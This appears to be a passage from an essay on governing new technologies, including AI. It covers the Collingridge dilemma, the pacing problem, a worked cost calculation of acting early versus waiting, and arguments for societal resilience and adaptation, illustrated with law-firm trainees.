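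Rigid rules fail when events do not follow the pattern their designers expected. The American rule for extra unemployment benefits compared current unemployment with the level two years earlier. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer much above that earlier level. States were about to lose the benefits while millions were still out of work, so in 2010 Congress had to let them compare with three years earlier instead. The bank rule has a different weakness because it relies on capital, a lagging indicator. Many banks that crossed the thresholds after 2008 could no longer be saved. A trigger therefore needs an override for unforeseen cases, preferably one that requires the minister to publish reasons.

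A legislature can also override a trigger. In 1997 Congress passed a formula that would cut doctors' fees under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, whenever spending ran above a target. It allowed one cut, in 2002, then postponed later cuts 17 times and repealed the formula in 2015. The unemployment trigger has lasted since 1970, probably because it pays people who need the money and no particular group loses. A wage subsidy for trainees would have a similar advantage, but an automatic limit on firms' use of AI would face well-organised opposition whenever it was about to take effect.

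## Acting early, waiting, or building resilience

Anyone who writes a trigger must decide how much measured harm should prompt a government to act. A low threshold may lead the government to restrict something harmless, while a high one may delay action until firms and households have reorganised around the technology. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

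### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge never set the dilemma out as a formal argument. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did it for him, roughly as follows:

1. A technology is in either an early stage or a late one.
2. In the early stage, people could change it cheaply, but they can't predict its harms well enough to know what to change.
3. In the late stage, the harms are plain, but changing the technology is slow and expensive.

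Collingridge concluded that controlling a technology is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", although the argument implies that control fails whether it is tried early or late. His main example was the car. In 1908 makers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could foresee the smog or the dependence on oil. By 1980 both problems were obvious, but hardly anyone could do without a car.

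Collingridge called the late condition entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Electricity supply also shows how planners can make entrenchment worse. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners fear shortages, so they build enough power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so demand rises to meet the forecast, which seems to prove the planners right.

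Organisations can become entrenched too. A law firm that stops taking trainees could start again the following year, but after ten years the partners who knew how to teach them may have retired, and clients will have got used to fees that don't cover training.

### Slow laws and late evidence

Lawyers complain of a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes this partly to citizens, who adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, and partly to increasingly dysfunctional government.

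A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because even a parliament that could pass any law in a day would not have known in 1908 what to do about suburbs. Speed would help more later, when the harm is known and each year of delay means more houses that people can reach only by car.

The evidence dilemma in the AI reports is Collingridge's dilemma with more emphasis on proof. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* as expecting policymakers to weigh imminent advances "without having a large body of scientific evidence available". Rules based on weak evidence may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but the harm may come before strong evidence is available. AI makes the choice harder because evidence about one generation of models may not apply to the next, so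 waiting doesn't always improve the evidence.

### Exceptions to the premises

*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) compared the dilemma with about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, and found exceptions to most of it.

A new technology can do harm in a familiar way. Engineers may know little about how a new factory process will develop, but they can measure the fuel it burns and the waste it leaves, and chemists already know what many of those substances do. According to Parson, most of the big successes in controlling pollution were of this kind.

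Engineers have also controlled some risks that they could not predict well. Nobody could list every way a nuclear reactor might fail, so designers added several layers of backup, and there were few enough operators for regulators to supervise closely. Parson puts the eventual toll of Chernobyl, the worst accident, at about 4,000 deaths. By one estimate, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010. Parson concedes that a few decades without many disasters are weaker evidence about rare catastrophes than about common accidents.

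Coal is a counterexample to the third premise. Few technologies were more entrenched, yet tighter controls on power stations reduced deaths without anyone having to replace the electricity grid. The same group had estimated 23,600 deaths for 2004, so the toll fell by over 40 per cent in six years.

Early control can be difficult or even impossible. In the 1970s, biologists were able to pause the first experiments that combined DNA from different species because few biologists did this work and public bodies paid for most of it. By 2016 hobbyists could buy a simple gene-editing kit for about $200. A government that wanted to stop them would have had to intervene much earlier, in the research that made the kits possible.

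The first premise is the weakest, because there is a lot of time between "early" and "late". Liebert and Schmidt (2010) note in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that Collingridge was not very specific about either word. Croy gives the example of the electric car, which was new in 1990. People could forecast its effects much better than they could have forecast those of the petrol car in 1908, because they had seen what petrol cars did.

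These exceptions mostly involve physical harm. Parson found that control was hardest when the harm arose through a previously unknown mechanism, when it depended heavily on how people responded, or when the technology was too broad to define precisely. Parson gives AI as one example of the last kind. The dilemma is therefore much less serious for exhaust fumes than for the higher-order effects of AI.

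### Keeping decisions easy to correct

Collingridge thought that trying to improve prediction was hopeless and argued instead for decisions that are easy to correct, where "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and then fixed at little expense. This means keeping several technologies in use, building many small units instead of a few large ones, and avoiding large unrecoverable costs. His cautionary examples included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle, which all took years to build and tied up a great deal of money.

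Collingridge's warning signs of inflexibility (long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and special infrastructure) suit power stations better than they suit changes in skills and habits. By those standards, a chatbot looks very flexible, and a law firm can cancel its subscription in an afternoon. But a firm that has hired no trainees for six years can't quickly replace the lawyers it would have trained. A firm that wants to keep its decision about AI easy to correct should therefore preserve its skills too, for example by keeping half its trainee posts and having those trainees draft some contracts unaided.

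Those posts cost money, and Croy's main objection is that someone has to decide how much to spend on flexibility. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring car exhaust, or said whether the mistakes it might catch would be serious or trivial. Croy also doubts that "keeping options open" means much, since every decision closes some options and opens others. The open options have to be good ones, and judging that requires the prediction that Collingridge had ruled out.

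Croy is right that flexibility can't entirely replace prediction, but a rough prediction is often enough. The firm needs to know that experienced lawyers take years to train and that it may want some later, but it doesn't need to know which year it will run short. Croy makes the modest and sensible proposal that when people know very little, they should pursue several different paths and make sure some are easy to reverse.

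### When waiting is better

A simple calculation shows how much the choice between acting early and waiting depends on entrenchment. Suppose a technology has a 0.2 chance of causing 100 units of harm. Control prevents all of the harm if it starts now, but causes a loss of 15 units, including any benefits people give up. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of 20 units, so acting now is better.

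The government could also wait until it knows whether the technology is harmful. It then pays for control only if it needs to, but late control prevents only a share *r* of the harm:

Average cost of waiting = 0.2 × (15 + 100 × (1 − r))

| Share of harm that late control prevents (r) | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | Act now, for 15 |
| 0.4 | 15 | Either |
| 0.6 | 11 | Wait |
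| 0.8 | 7 | Wait |

Waiting is better whenever *r*, the share of the harm that late control prevents, is above 0.4. It is better even if late control prevents only half the harm, because four times out of five the government never has to pay for control. If the chance of harm were 0.5 instead of 0.2, waiting would be better only if late control prevented more than 85 per cent of the harm.

Now suppose that *r* starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 a year as the technology becomes entrenched. If the truth becomes known after eight years, *r* is 0.2 by then and the government should act now. A warning system that revealed the truth after four years would raise *r* to 0.6 and make waiting the better choice. The average cost would fall from 15 to 11, so the government should be willing to pay up to 4 for the system. Halving the speed of entrenchment would have the same value, since *r* would then be 0.6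 after eight years. Doing both would reduce the cost to 7.

Real warnings are less reliable. Suppose the four-year warning is right only 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the technology is harmful. The government then sometimes pays to control a harmless technology and sometimes misses a harmful one until year eight. The average cost goes back up to 15, so the warning system is worth nothing.

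The example favors early action by assuming that officials already know which control will work. Early control would be worse than doing nothing if it prevented less than three-quarters of the harm, which Collingridge would have expected to happen often. The calculation also supports Croy's objection, since nobody can say that slower entrenchment is worth 4 without at least guessing the size and probability of the harm.

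### The case for resilience

Acting early and waiting both require someone to identify the harm before it has fully occurred. Resilience is the ability to absorb harm, recover from it and adapt, including when nobody predicted it. Its strongest supporters think governments should put much more of their effort into building it.

Part of their case comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no central office could collect it all. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Similarly, a partner in a law firm knows which clients will pay for a trainee's time, and a teacher knows which pupils have stopped doing their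 own homework. They can respond within a week, while ministry officials may take a year to hear of such changes.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, cite similar reasoning about AI, that decentralised systems adapt better because the people in them have better information about local failures. But according to the same research, decentralised markets produce too many harmful goods. The law firm illustrates why. Its partners may know that the profession will need experienced advocates in 2040, but a firm that pays to train them may lose them to one that doesn't, so Hayek's argument works best when people have a reason to act on what they know.

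The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar ideas to danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to prevent harm in advance, with resilience. The argument for relying mainly on resilience has roughly these steps:

1. People can't predict most of the dangers they will face.
2. Money spent on preventing a danger that never comes is mostly wasted.
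3. Wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against nearly any danger.
4. Trying things out on a small scale reveals dangers while they are still small, and adds to that knowledge.

Suppose a country faces ten technologies like the one in the calculation. Controlling them all now costs 150. If general preparations cost 40 and halve whatever harm occurs, the average total, including the remaining harm, is 140. Now suppose officials failed to foresee three of the ten harms. They can then control only seven technologies, and the average total for early control rises to 165, while the total for general preparations is still 140. The example shows why preparing for a wide range of harms can be better than targeting specific ones, but the figures are invented, and preparations that did not reduce harm would waste 40.

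Wildavsky accepted that preventing a danger is better than recovering from it when the danger is predictable and people know what to do about it. The disagreement is about how often both conditions hold.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025, has warned against regulating AI before lawmakers understand it. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, in 2021, for example, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT came out the next year with no single purpose, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. They could add them only because they had not yet passed the law. Rules also become entrenched as firms hire staff and buy software to comply with them. Ball is not against all rules, however. He opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024 but praised the restraint of those who drafted SB 53, which mostly requires developers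 to disclose what they are doing.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is the most recent version of the case. It sorts opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Many AI company leaders take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics share this view, so they concentrate on slowing AI's progress. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to accept both AI's potential and the obstacles.

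In medicine, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe, whereas an enthusiast may ignore the trials and a sceptic may look no further than the delay. They expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, had already put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

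Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so controlling them can be only one of several defences. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and want to make it central. If organisations do change slowly, society has time to build resilience.

### From a slogan to a plan

Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that searches for "AI resilience" in Britain rose by 4,500 per cent in a year, and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. Simons and colleagues warn that companies also use the word "resilience" when they argue against regulation. A company that tells others to become resilient may be shifting responsibility for its own products onto them.

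*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops an AI capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety policy works on the first two stages. Adaptation takes those two as given and works on the other three. The table shows the paper's example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff, and applies the same stages to law trainees.

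| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Fake emails | Law trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Harmful use | Make staff names and addresses harder to find | Give public contracts only to firms that train juniors |
| Defence | The first harm | Train staff to spot the emails, and limit who can open secret files | Teach drafting in law schools if firms stop teaching it |
| Remedy | Wider damage | Plant false documents among the real ones | Help experienced paralegals qualify as advocates |

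Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling the models will get harder as they become cheaper to make. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls also stop good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to both terrorists and medical students.

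Societies have adapted to harms before. Speed limits, safety campaigns and people's own caution have cut pedestrian deaths in Britain. If someone manipulates an election with AI, a country can rerun it, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done with elections that went wrong for various reasons. But it took decades to reduce smoking after its harms were widely understood.

Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework is an attempt to measure how well prepared a country is. It has three parts:

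- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers what helps just after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff or making suppliers of synthetic DNA check their customers.

They tried it on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The trial suggested some useful improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security for government computer systems. They didn't score the country because they had no standard of adequate resilience to compare it with. Some of the data also came from the Global Health Security Index, whose record in the pandemic was mixed. The trial did not cover jobs, education or trust, so it would not have picked up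 a shortage of trainees.

Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to assess how a company strengthens or weakens everyone else's resilience. Their version has 16 indicators for companies that supply AI agents, including how much the agents may do without approval, how quickly someone can stop them and whether the company reports incidents publicly. They applied it to 21 public documents from Microsoft. The documents covered security products and tests of the agents' abilities well, but had less on emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed and disclosing incidents, all of which could cost the company money or embarrass it. The exercise covers only one company and measures only what it publishes, so Microsoft may do more or less than it describes. Still, a regulator could use the indicators to decide what to make companies disclose.

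### Where resilience is not enough

Resilience works only if a society can survive the mistake. If the harm in the earlier calculation were 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would be better only if late control could prevent more than 94 per cent of it. General preparations that halved the harm would still leave 500. For an engineered epidemic, it therefore makes sense to test models and restrict dangerous materials in advance, as well as to stockpile medicine. Most supporters of resilience could agree with this, since Wildavsky allowed for some anticipation and Kapoor and colleagues want a mixture of defences.

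Gradual disempowerment is a harder case because the elections, strikes and public pressure that a society might use to recover would no longer work.

Change may also come faster than people can adapt. If a law degree takes three years and AI alters what firms want from juniors every two, each class will graduate prepared for a job that has already changed. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against its risks. This challenges Kapoor and colleagues' expectation that organisations will change slowly but does not refute it, because an organisation can adopt AI quickly and still adapt to it slowly. An electricity company might install AI in its control room within months and then take years to learn how to run the grid when the AI fails, so slow change delays safeguards as well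 as benefits.

The costs of adaptation can fall on people who can't afford them. Suppose AI raises most people's incomes by a total of 2 per cent of national income, while a small group of workers loses 0.5 per cent. The winners could compensate the losers in full and keep three-quarters of their gain, but nothing forces them to. Britain proved resilient in the early nineteenth century and grew richer as a whole, but the earnings of its handloom weavers fell by more than half, and many of them did not live to share in the country's success. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that compensation could even exceed what workers had earned. A government would have to arrange this before the workers lost their bargaining power as well as their jobs.

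### What a resilient government needs to know

Hayek and Wildavsky seem to present resilience as a way to govern without knowing much about society. This is nearly true of unemployment benefit, which supports a household whatever caused the job loss.

But the benefit has to be designed for the right people. If AI mainly keeps young people from getting a first job, as the American payroll data suggest, a generous, well-run benefit could still miss most of those affected, because they usually can't claim it. To notice this, a government would need up-to-date figures on young people who are out of work, including those who haven't claimed anything, and it would need to check that its help reached them. This requires much less information than forecasting AI's effects on every occupation, but more than many governments now have.

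More specific measures need more knowledge. Bernardi and colleagues recommend a cycle that starts with identifying and forecasting risks, then moves to choosing a response and measuring how well it works. Filling in the last column of the table above required some idea of how law firms train people and what happens if they stop.

How much foresight a government needs depends mainly on how long recovery takes. It can replace a lost wage within weeks, so it can wait until the loss occurs. But if it takes ten years to produce an experienced advocate, a government that waits until the courts run short will be short for ten years. To avoid that, it would have to count trainees now and estimate how many advocates the courts will need in ten years.
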